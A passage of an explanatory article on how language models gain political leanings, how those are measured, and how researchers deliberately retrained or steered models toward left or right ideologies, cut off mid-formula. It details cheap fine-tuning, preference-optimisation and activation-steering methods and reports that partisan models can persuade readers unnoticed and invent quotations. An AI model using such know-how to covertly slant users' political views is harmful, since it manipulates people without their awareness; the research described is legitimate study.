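# Training language models toward a political ideology, and whether their values should follow the party in power

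## How a language model comes to express political views, and how they are measured

A language model is a computer program trained first to predict the next word in very large amounts of text, and then to answer people. Its answers to questions about taxation, abortion or immigration often favour one political side. The side they favour on a given test is the model's political lean. Developers can move that lean deliberately or by accident, and doing so deliberately costs very little compared with building the model. Researchers have made openly right-wing and left-wing models, the chatbot Grok has shifted under its owner, Elon Musk, and the governments of China and the United States have both written rules about the political content of models. People disagree about whether a model's values should change when a new party takes power.

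In this debate, "values" usually means the preferences and opinions that appear in a model's answers, whether or not they reflect anything deeper.

### The stages of training

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The developer feeds the model huge collections of web pages, books and articles, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, until it predicts the next word well. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 sentence openings to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, one from before the later stages of training and one from after. The base version continued "Medicare for All would", an opening about a plan for universal public health insurance, with "be a disaster for the American people". It continued an opening about federal diversity programmes with "not only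 a good idea, they are the law". A base model continues in whatever voice the opening suggests, so it has no single politics in the ordinary sense. The mix of pretraining text determines which voices it produces most readily.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Most of it is fine-tuning, which changes the weights again by training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are questions paired with answers to imitate, and the model learns to produce similar answers. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, illustrates the effect with the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model is likely to continue with another question, such as one about Germany, but after supervised fine-tuning it answers "Paris". Timoneda cites earlier research in which about 13,000 examples, and in one case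 only 1,000, were enough to teach this behaviour even on subjects the examples didn't cover. Fine-tuning can teach political habits in the same way. If the example answers about welfare all take one side, the model learns to take that side as well as to follow the question-and-answer format.

The next stage, preference optimisation, uses comparisons between answers. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second program called a reward model learns to predict the rankings. The developer then trains the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation needs less computation because it drops the reward model. It takes pairs of answers, one marked better, and adjusts the language model's weights to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Both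 methods require somebody to decide what makes one answer to a question about abortion better than another. Developers write rulebooks for this, which raters apply together with their own judgement.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in a model, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues published in 2021, takes much less. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix *W* and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 correction to it needs two thin matrices of 32,768 numbers each, or roughly 0.4% of the original in total. These thin matrices, called the adapter, can be trained on example answers or preference pairs. The adapter fits in a small file, and its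 owner can attach it to the model or remove it at will. A group without the means to build a model can therefore still politically retrain one whose weights are public.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, such as "give both sides of contested questions", that the operator places before every conversation. It does not change the model's weights. An operator can rewrite it in minutes and undo the change just as quickly, but someone who downloads the weights does not get the prompt with them. Timoneda distinguishes the model from the product people use, which adds a system prompt, filters and other software. Outsiders, Timoneda observes, usually cannot tell which part produced a given answer. Activation steering changes the model's internal signals while it runs. Tam found a direction in those signals that separates the tweets of Republican and Democratic members of Congress.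 Pushing Llama along that direction intensified partisan content, though sometimes for the wrong party.

### Why most models start left of centre

Most models score on the left in most political tests. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. All 66 fell in one narrow region left of the parliamentary average. The lean was mild, and the models' average position was closest to two centrist parties, the Green Liberals and the Centre.

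Training text is the most thoroughly measured explanation. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the text behind three open models and had other language models classify each document. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents took a political side, but among those there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the post-training data of one model, OLMo 3, the ratio rose to about 6.3 in the supervised examples and 4.5 in the preference pairs. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the text correlated strongly with the positions of the models (0.88 on average), and the OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as its later versions. However, eight issues are few, and a correlation does not show that changing the text would change the model. Some causal evidence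 comes from earlier experiments, summarised in *MillStone* (2025), in which pretraining on politically slanted text shifted a model's output. The evidence on post-training data is mixed, as *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), which studied issues from US Supreme Court cases, found no significant link between models' leanings and their post-training text.

Human raters are a second possible source of a model's political views. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Conservatives rated the same answers as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Models tuned on liberal ratings differed by 5 percentage points from models tuned on conservative ratings, so raters' politics can affect a model. But the experiment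 used prompts about gender and measured emotional awareness and toxicity, so it doesn't show whether liberal raters make a model express more left-wing political views.

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested open reward models on paired left-wing and right-wing statements, and all of them scored the left-wing statements higher. The researchers then trained reward models only on data about truth and falsehood, after removing explicitly political content, and 11 of 12 still scored the left-wing statements higher. Raters' political opinions can hardly explain that result, so something in the underlying models, or in how the factual data relate to political language, must contribute.

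The third candidate, safety training (training against harmful or offensive output), has the weakest support. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the goals developers train for already overlap with left-wing moral priorities. In *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (2025), Neuman, Coleman and colleagues similarly argue that cautious developers reward avoiding harm and treating people fairly because these values are the least likely to cause offence, and that liberals stress them more than conservatives do. The argument is plausible, but neither work separates safety training from the rest of post-training. Some of Neuman and colleagues' evidence comes from asking models how fine-tuning had affected them, which, they concede, models have no record of. They directly compare only one pair of models, the base and fine-tuned versions of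 Llama 3.1 8B. The fine-tuned version was 11% more liberal on average over twelve scales, but results ranged from 95% more liberal on a sexism scale to 33% less liberal on an empathy scale.

Researchers disagree about whether the lean arises before or during post-training. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, found that fine-tuned models were generally further left than base models. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that base models also gave mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, though the skew was milder. The clearest evidence that post-training matters concerns countries rather than parties. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven pairs of base and fine-tuned models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented dispute. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral.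 Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had no significant preference as a base model but favoured China at odds of roughly 18 to one after fine-tuning. However, a base model can look neutral because it answers questionnaires badly, and Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their base models may have leanings the test did not detect. The most likely explanation is that the pretraining text gives the model a lean and post-training makes it stronger and more consistent.

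Post-training also makes models take sides less often. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measured models' agreement with politicians' social media posts. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% in the base version of Google's Gemma to 22.1% in the fine-tuned version, and it also rose in the Llama and Qwen models.

### Political compass tests and forced choice

Researchers most often measure a model's political lean with the Political Compass Test, a public website from 2001. It presents 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. A formula turns the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Faulborn and colleagues object that the test is not a scientific instrument. Its makers have published little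 about how they developed or tested the statements, some of the wording is loaded, and one item asks about astrology.

Chatbots often decline to choose an answer, so researchers force them to. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, first gave the Political Compass test to ten models without pressing them to choose, and four never picked an option. Most of the unusable answers stated that the model had no opinions, and nearly two thirds gave arguments for both sides. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, complied when the prompt demanded that it choose one option and warned that the questioner would otherwise lose their job. Its answers then depended on trivial wording. It agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view", and it contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements.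 Both models in this part of the study stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the test's chart, but each model's most extreme results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the same chart.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) confirmed and measured this problem in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They ran the test on eight open models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and option order for each condition. Changing the language alone often moved a result by 0.5 to 0.8 points. They also reconstructed the scoring formula and found that a program that always picks the first option scores +4.36, on the authoritarian side. Shuffling the options cancels this error but introduces another, because a model that answers at random then scores in the exact centre. The smallest model scored there, and its individual answers leaned left or right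 no more consistently than coin flips, so a centrist score can reflect either moderation or random answers. The larger models still leaned left-libertarian after averaging across all these variations, so format alone does not explain their lean.

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on eight collections of text, some political and some neutral, changing only a small part of the weights, and collected 2,693 test results. Fine-tuning changed the scores significantly, and neutral text did so about as often as political text. A changed score after political training is therefore weak evidence by itself that the political content caused the change. The experimenter needs a second model, trained on neutral text, for comparison.

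### Open questions, model judges and human yardsticks

The obvious remedy is to let the model write freely and then classify its answers. Because there can be tens of thousands of them, researchers use another model as the classifier. Faulborn and colleagues took statements from the compass test and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, and asked for responses to each in 30 ways, including a version with the opposite political meaning. A classifier labelled every answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. They scored left-wing and right-wing statements separately, taking the share of agreeing answers minus the share of disagreeing ones. They then subtracted the left score from the right score and halved the result, which gives a figure from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If a model agrees with both a statement and its opposite, the two answers rightly cancel out.

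Judges of this kind also make mistakes. Faulborn and colleagues checked their classifier against human labels and discarded about a third of the data because the classifier's confidence was too low. Ceron and colleagues' classifiers correctly identified 75% of right-leaning news articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones. Debevc and colleagues found that automated judges agreed on the broad stance of an answer but not on subtler qualities such as its directness. A judge may also have the same political lean as the model it scores. Timoneda used two judges from different developers and checked them against human coding, which is a reasonable minimum.

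Tam found that the fine-tuned Llama gave balanced replies to every political opening, and suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may be an artefact of forcing models to choose an answer. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) provides evidence against this explanation. It measured which arguments appear in free answers, which come first and which are developed most, and found that all eight models leaned left-libertarian on all three measures. The two results are compatible, since replies can list both sides and still usually open with the same one.

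Any score also needs to be compared with the views of real people, because the centre of the compass chart doesn't correspond to any actual population. Comparing a model's answers with those of survey respondents or elected politicians shows whose answers it resembles. The result depends heavily on the population chosen, since an answer near the middle in Switzerland may be well to the left in Texas.

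### What a model says, does and can argue

Questionnaires record a model's answers about principles and proposals. Barmettler also gave models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and asked for a yes or no on each. The models had agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire but agreed most with the centre on the referendums, and a model's questionnaire position did not predict its votes. Two models, Grok and Mistral, voted no on more than four fifths of the proposals, both progressive and conservative, which looks like a bias against change. The comparison covers only eight models, and GPT-5.4 matched the real outcome in 47 of 48 votes, so some of the results may have been in its training data. Even so, inferring from a questionnaire how a model will handle a concrete decision is risky.

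A user can get a model to argue for political views far from its default ones. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 when nobody had asked it to take a side. When Debevc and colleagues told it to answer as a believer in free markets, its score rose to +6.94, and when they told it to answer as a Marxist, it fell to −7.42. That range is nearly the full width of the scale, and it required no change to the weights. Assigning a political role had much less effect when the researchers had models sort hate speech from other text, changing the estimated probability of hate only modestly.

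Users can also change a model's answers without assigning it a role. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations in which simulated users revealed their politics in small talk before asking a political question. Several commercial systems answered conservatives and liberals differently. Default answers measured with an anonymous user may therefore differ from those a model gives someone who has revealed that they are conservative or liberal.

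## Early experiments: making right-wing and left-wing models on purpose

Researchers began building openly partisan chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, gave ChatGPT 15 political tests, and its answers scored as left-leaning on 14 of them. He then built a model with the opposite lean, called RightWingGPT. Rozado (2023) explains in *Danger in the Machine* that he wanted to show that changing the politics of an advanced model was possible and very cheap. He argues in the same work that AI systems should stay neutral on most questions of value, so he did not mean RightWingGPT as a product to copy.

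### RightWingGPT, LeftWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT

Rozado started from Davinci, an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT. The training set contained 354 right-leaning answers to questions from political tests and 224 longer answers to other political questions. Rozado chose the answers by hand, drawing partly on writers such as Thomas Sowell, Milton Friedman and Roger Scruton, and used another OpenAI model to create more examples by rewording the questions. The answers favoured the traditional family, low taxes, larger defence budgets and some loss of civil liberties in return for protection from crime and terrorism. A libertarian would reject parts of this version of right-wing politics.

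Trialling, training and testing RightWingGPT cost less than $300 in computing, excluding Rozado's labour and OpenAI's spending on building Davinci. The model consistently gave right-of-centre answers on political tests whose questions had not been used to train it. However, political tests cover similar issues, so this result mainly shows that the model could handle new wordings of familiar issues.

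In a larger experiment, published as *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado fine-tuned a left-wing, a right-wing and a "depolarizing" version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service, running the training on its own computers with examples that customers uploaded, so people could change a model's politics without access to its weights. For the left-wing and right-wing models, Rozado used book excerpts and text from publications chosen by their ratings from AllSides, a company that labels news outlets by political leaning. The third model, DepolarizingGPT, was meant to combine left-wing and right-wing perspectives, and its text came from a think tank with that goal.

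| Model | Main sources of text | Snippets | Tokens (words or parts of words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, books by Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, books by Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | Institute for Cultural Evolution, Steve McIntosh's *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

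For each of the three training sets, Rozado also had GPT-3.5 write left-leaning, right-leaning or depolarising replies to political questions, then trained GPT-3.5 on them. The model could evidently already write such replies when asked, and the training made one kind its default.

Rozado trained each model for two epochs and then gave it 11 political tests. For comparison, 24 ordinary chatbots had averaged −3.69 on the economic axis of the Political Compass and −4.19 on the social axis, which is left-libertarian. RightWingGPT scored in the right-leaning regions of the tests, LeftWingGPT in the left-leaning regions, and DepolarizingGPT nearer the centre. Rozado plots these scores without listing them, so their values can only be estimated. He attributes DepolarizingGPT's central scores to mostly moderate answers rather than strong opinions that cancelled out.

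### PoliTune: training on pairs of opposing answers

In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) gave their models answers to avoid as well as answers to imitate, whereas RightWingGPT learned only from answers to imitate. They trained two small open models, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, and used the much larger Llama 3 70B to prepare the data.

The right-leaning material came from Truth Social, a social network with a conservative audience, and the left-leaning material came from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. Many posts on both sites were unsuitable, so the large model graded each one from 0 to 3. A post with no political content scored 0, one from the wrong side scored 1, and one that expressed the intended ideology scored 2 or 3. For each post that passed, the large model wrote a question that the post could answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning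 examples for supervised fine-tuning.

Models trained on these examples picked up the style of social media along with its politics, and their replies were often short and poorly argued. Agiza and colleagues therefore had the large model write new answers, starting with a preferred answer from the intended political side. Then, told to act as a supporter of the opposing party, the model wrote a rejected answer of similar length that covered similar points. This matching matters because a model trained on long preferred answers and short rejected ones might just learn to write longer answers. The final sets held 2,800 right-leaning pairs and 2,300 left-leaning pairs.

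Some pairs went beyond policy and taught the model which sources to trust. For a question about how the model made sure its sources were credible, the preferred right-wing answer named the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, Fox News and Breitbart, and the rejected answer named the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the BBC.

The training method was direct preference optimisation. Call the preferred answer A and the rejected answer B. Let *p* be the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and *q* the probability that the original model would have given it. For each pair, the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

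loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( *p*(A) / *q*(A) ) − ln( *p*(B) / *q*(B) ) ] )

The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The part in square brackets measures how much more likely A has become relative to B since training began. The constant β, which Agiza and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the model must move from the original before the loss becomes small.

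Before training, *p* equals *q* for both answers, so the bracket is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training makes A 20 times more probable and B 20 times less probable. The bracket becomes ln 20 + ln 20, or about 5.99. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.599, and σ(0.599) is about 0.645, so the loss falls to 0.438. Making each word of a 100-word answer about 3% more probable is enough to make the whole answer 20 times more probable, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words.

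The loss depends only on how much the probability of A changes relative to that of B. It would also be 0.438 if A became half as probable and B became 800 times less probable. The method can therefore push a model away from one party's views without making the intended answers more common.

Agiza and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on a single graphics card. They processed 64 examples at a time, so one pass through the 2,800 right-leaning pairs took only 44 updates to the weights.

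The researchers repeatedly asked each model for its ideology and its opinions of the Republican Party, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. GPT-4 scored every reply from 0 (very left-leaning) to 20 (very right-leaning), with 10 as the centre. The models also took the Political Compass test during training. Right-leaning data moved Llama's scores close to 20 and moved both models to the right on the compass. Left-leaning data moved Llama to the left on both measures. The evidence for a left-wing Mistral is weaker and consists of sample replies. In one, the left-trained Mistral called public education a fundamental right, while the right-trained version called it "a joke". In another, the left-trained version described itself as a libertarian. The GPT-4 scores also come from a few blunt questions about parties and politicians, which a model can answer in a partisan way without having consistent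 views on policy.

### What political training does to the rest of the model

Rozado and the PoliTune team mainly asked whether the political change had worked. Two members of that team later examined its side effects. Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*, proposed judging partisan models on four qualities:

- **Effectiveness:** whether the model expresses the intended ideology.
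- **Fairness:** whether it treats people on both sides alike.
- **Truthfulness:** whether it avoids common falsehoods.
- **Persuasiveness:** whether its arguments change readers' opinions.

They applied these standards to Llama and Mistral models trained on the PoliTune pairs. They also tested seven models, including the same two without that training, using system prompts that told each model to act as a left-wing or right-wing person.

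Both role-play prompts and training moved the models' political scores. Llama and Mistral tended to score further left when prompted than when trained, whichever side they were meant to represent, probably because a prompt leaves the model's original lean in place. Training therefore had a clear advantage only when the target was on the right.

That advantage came with weaker reasoning. On multiple-choice questions about formal logic and logical fallacies, the original Mistral got 50.6% right, the left-trained version 45.0%, and the right-trained version 26.6%, barely better than guessing among four options. Llama fell from 61.1% to 51.2% after left-wing training but hardly changed after right-wing training, so neither ideology was consistently more damaging. Korver and colleagues suspect that the cause was the quality of the training data, which came from social media and had not been checked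 for accuracy. Their design cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of these particular examples.

The fairness test used 40 short descriptions of invented Americans, and each model completed a sentence about each person. Every description appeared twice, once with "liberal" and once with "conservative". Scores ran from −10 to +10, and positive scores meant kinder treatment of conservatives. Mistral scored 0.50 when trained to be right-wing and 2.50 when told to play a right-winger. The corresponding left-wing scores were −1.25 and −3.25. Llama showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. A model told to act like a partisan was thus more hostile to ordinary people on the other side than a model trained to be one. The difference was less consistent for famous politicians. Left-trained Llama was less angry than its role-playing version, but the two Mistrals were about equal.

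The right-wing models were less truthful on politically sensitive questions, especially those about religion and conspiracy theories, and the right-trained Mistral did worst of all. Left-wing training improved accuracy on these questions. The two training sets came from different websites and differed in more than ideology, so the results don't show that conservative views in general make a model less truthful.

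In a test of persuasiveness, 192 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, gave their opinions on abortion regulation, universal healthcare and a carbon tax before and after reading a model's argument. Models that wrote more angrily about politicians tended to change more opinions (a correlation of 0.64), though with so few models this link is only suggestive. Readers' ratings of how persuasive an argument was had almost no relation to how far opinions moved (a correlation of −0.02), so people may not notice when a partisan model is influencing them.

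### Setting political lean through the reward

In both early projects, the political change was spread across thousands of examples. A reader of the PoliTune data could see which answer won each comparison but not how much each consideration counted. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, September 2026) turned political lean into an adjustable number.

They started from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models, a long document on how the models should behave. With the help of a Claude model, they broke it down into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty or helps someone do harm. Liberal argument and conservative argument were separate criteria, so an answer that developed both sides scored differently from one that developed neither. For the experiments, they kept 89 criteria that varied enough to be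 useful.

A language model scored each candidate answer on every criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of these scores. The researchers estimated the initial weights from how the model ranked answers when guided by the constitution. To steer to the right, they raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, leaving the other weights unchanged.

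In an invented example, one answer scores 3 for liberal argument and 1 for conservative argument, and its total reward is 5. Another has these two scores reversed and a total reward of 4. If the conservative weight rises by 0.5 and the liberal weight falls by 0.5, the first answer's total drops to 4 (5 + 0.5 − 1.5) and the second's rises to 5 (4 + 1.5 − 0.5), so the second answer now ranks higher. Gaebler and colleagues picked the highest-scoring answer to each question in this way and fine-tuned the model on those answers.

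They did this with three open models of 12 to 20 billion parameters, using 2,000 questions on 25 American political topics. Another language model judged whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each answer better. Raising the conservative weight moved all three models to the right, including on topics left out of training. Two of the three, Gemma and Qwen, could reach or pass both ends of the range the researchers found among existing commercial and open models.

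Side effects were milder than in the PoliTune models. General knowledge and the ability to follow instructions stayed broadly stable across the settings, although some trained models scored below the originals. Changing the political weights had little effect on how harmful the answers were, but rewarding helpfulness more strongly made some models more liberal, particularly Gemma. The PoliTune audit used different models and tests, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that political training does not have to severely damage a model's reasoning.

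If a developer publishes an explicit weight, outsiders can check what the developer rewarded. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that making the weight explicit does not determine what it should be. One proposal is to take the target from the votes of a simulated citizen assembly.

### Steering without retraining

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used activation steering to shift Llama 3.1 8B's political answers. The model has 1,024 attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the word the model is working on. The researchers fed it 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts and tested how accurately each head's signals could be used to tell the two apart. The best head's accuracy was 90%.

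They then selected the 256 most informative heads. In each, they averaged the signals for liberal texts and for conservative texts and took the difference between the averages as the political direction. While the model answered questions, they changed each selected head as follows:

new signal = old signal + α × *s* × *v*

Here *v* is the direction, *s* is how much the head's signals normally vary along it, and α is the strength of the push. Reversing *v* pushes the model toward the other political side.

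At a strength of 25, the model's Political Compass results in English moved toward the intended side under all 11 wordings of the prompt. Directions found in English text also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but outside English the model often stopped giving usable answers. On a test of 62 statements, a push to the liberal side in Turkish raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8, and a push to the conservative side in Romanian raised it from 2.9 to 25.6. With about half the answers missing, the calculated position is poor evidence of a political change. In English the number of unusable answers never rose above 1.4.

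Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, studied what a steered model writes when it has no list of options to choose from. Tam used the same Llama model and a direction learned from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The model carried more political information than its direct answers showed. Signals along the learned direction correctly ranked pairs of tweets, one Republican and one Democratic, about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet came from, it was right only 64% of the time, partly because many tweets contain nothing partisan.

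Pushing the model along the direction could reverse its conclusion. It wrote that universal public health insurance would be "more equitable and effective" after a leftward push and "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a rightward one. In other cases only the style changed. Both versions opposed repealing the health insurance law known as Obamacare, but one quoted a Democratic senator and the other cited medical associations. Steering also affected answers to some questions that were not openly political. Asked where in the United States to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle after a leftward push, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Des Moines after a rightward one. Its advice on buying a car showed no political pattern.

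Most worryingly, the steered model attributed made-up statements to real people who might plausibly have held those views, including a Republican congressman and Barack Obama. Tam tested 150 prompts but describes these effects through examples, so their frequency is unknown. Removing the partisan signal did not reliably make the model neutral. Without it, the model gave a plain biography of Bernie Sanders, but its answer on public health insurance still sounded conservative and its answer on Obamacare still leaned left.

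Steering is easier to adjust than fine-tuning, and it leaves the model unchanged once it is switched off. But it requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots do not have. It also seems cruder at present, given the unusable answers and invented quotations, although nobody has compared the two methods on the same model and questions.

### Does a new score mean new values?

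All these methods change a model's answers on political tests. Kamal and colleagues found that training on neutral text can change them too, and neither Rozado nor Agiza and colleagues trained a neutral model for comparison. But their left-wing and right-wing models started from the same place and moved in opposite directions. General disturbance from training would not explain that, so the political content must have caused much of the change.

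Random noise is also unlikely to explain the results. Rozado repeated each test ten times with different wording around the questions, and scores typically varied by only about 8% of their average. The choice of test mattered more. The Nolan Test, one of the 11, rated most ordinary chatbots as moderate, while nearly all the others placed them on the left.

It is harder to say what had changed inside the models, but part of the change was in their willingness to take sides. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5 and of a very small Llama model. They collected free-form responses to 105 political statements and used another model to classify each response by its degree of agreement or as a refusal to take a position. The ordinary GPT-3.5 avoided a position 92.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the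 left-wing version and 1.7% for the right-wing version. For Llama, avoidance fell from 55% to 3.5% in the left-wing version and 12.6% in the right-wing version. A forced-choice test would record these changes as movement to the left or right and miss that the original models had mostly declined to choose.

Political training may also teach a model to play a role. Paul Kronlund-Drouault suggests in *Propaganda is All You Need* (2024) that preference optimisation changes a model only superficially, much like a role-play prompt, but does not test this. Rozado's synthetic data fit the hypothesis, since GPT-3.5 could already write in every political voice it was later trained to adopt. The reasoning losses and the different treatment of ordinary people in Korver and colleagues' audit show that training and role-play prompts do not have identical effects, but neither result shows that trained models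 hold their new views more deeply.

A model trained toward an ideology sometimes learns its vocabulary without its positions. One PoliTune reply, apparently from a left-trained Llama, strongly agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, and justified this by promising "a more equitable economy for everyone". The Political Compass scores agreement with that statement as right-wing, but a judge reading for tone would place the reply on the left.

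If a model had acquired values in a fuller sense, they should also affect what it does when nobody asks for its opinion. The fairness test comes closest to checking this. In that test, the right-trained Llama and Mistral treated liberals and conservatives more evenly than their role-playing versions did, even though the trained models tended to score further right. A stronger test, which none of these experiments ran, would give one trained model many kinds of work, such as summarising news, giving advice and choosing between job applicants, and check whether the same slant appeared each time, even when the model was told to be neutral.

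## The simulated citizen assembly and the proposal to lean toward election winners

If a model's values are more than superficial, its choices should at least be consistent. A model that prefers a tax cut to a new railway, and the railway to a larger army, should also prefer the tax cut to the larger army. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested many models for this kind of consistency and compared their political preferences. They then retrained one model to match the votes of a simulated citizen assembly, a panel of invented Americans played by another model.

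In February 2025, the month the paper appeared, co-author Dan Hendrycks told WIRED that election results would be a good default for the politics of AI models. His suggestion was separate from the experiment, which used no election results.

### From forced choices to a utility function

The researchers assembled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a national carbon tax in the United States, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which each model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair ten times in each order, because some models tend to pick the same letter regardless of what it stands for.

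The share of answers favouring an outcome gives the probability that the model prefers it. A utility function summarises many such preferences by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Since models don't always answer the same way, Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much the utility fluctuates. The predicted probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then:

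P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²) )

The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. Suppose *x* has an average utility of 1.0, *y* has 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference between the averages is 0.8 and the square root of the summed variances is 1. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.8, and Φ(0.8) is about 0.79, so the model should choose *x* about 79% of the time. A program adjusts the averages and variances until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the program uses only about 9,000 of them because it concentrates on pairs whose order is still unclear.

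The researchers checked the fitted numbers on pairs the program had not used. The numbers predicted 92.0% of the choices that OpenAI's GPT-4o made between them, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

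Forced choices can produce unstable answers, as Röttger and colleagues found with the Political Compass. Mazeika and colleagues therefore repeated their questions with typos, different option labels and translations into six other languages, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar. They also argue that a model that always picks "A" may be expressing indifference. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it always took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and always took the car when they lowered it to $1,000.

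These results are good evidence that large models have a stable ranking of outcomes, at least when asked for one. They are weaker evidence of deeper values, since a model that played the same character every time would also produce a consistent ranking. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

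Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although its answers to direct questions may contradict this preference. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers should measure these utilities and change them deliberately, an approach they call "utility control".

### Comparing models with simulated politicians

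To study politics, the team wrote 150 proposals for American policy, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and fitted each model's utilities for them. For comparison, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer the same questions while playing more than 30 politicians and party averages. The role instructions could be as short as "You are Joe Biden."

Every model and simulated politician now had a list of 150 numbers. The researchers used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions along which such lists differ most, to place them on a two-dimensional map. In the version of the paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Mazeika and colleagues report that the first direction, which separated left from right, accounted for 74.0% of the variation and the second for 8.8%. Most of the language models were close together on the map, which the researchers interpret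 as consistent with earlier findings of a left-wing lean.

The politicians on this map are only Llama's imitations, and Llama's knowledge ended in December 2023. Its versions of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had almost identical preferences, with a correlation of 0.98, which suggests that Llama was partly imitating a generic left-wing politician. Barmettler's comparison with the recorded answers of real Swiss politicians is more reliable.

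### Training Llama on the assembly's votes

A citizen assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who study a question, discuss it and try to reach a common position. Mazeika and colleagues consider such assemblies a reasonable source of values for a model because they represent the population and let every participant contribute. For their simulation, they drew six invented citizens for each question and had Llama 3.3 70B answer as each one. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce the votes.

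Suppose the question is whether a national carbon tax (A) is preferable to a two-point rise in interest rates to fight inflation (B), and four of the six citizens choose A. The target *p* is 4/6, or 0.67. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss:

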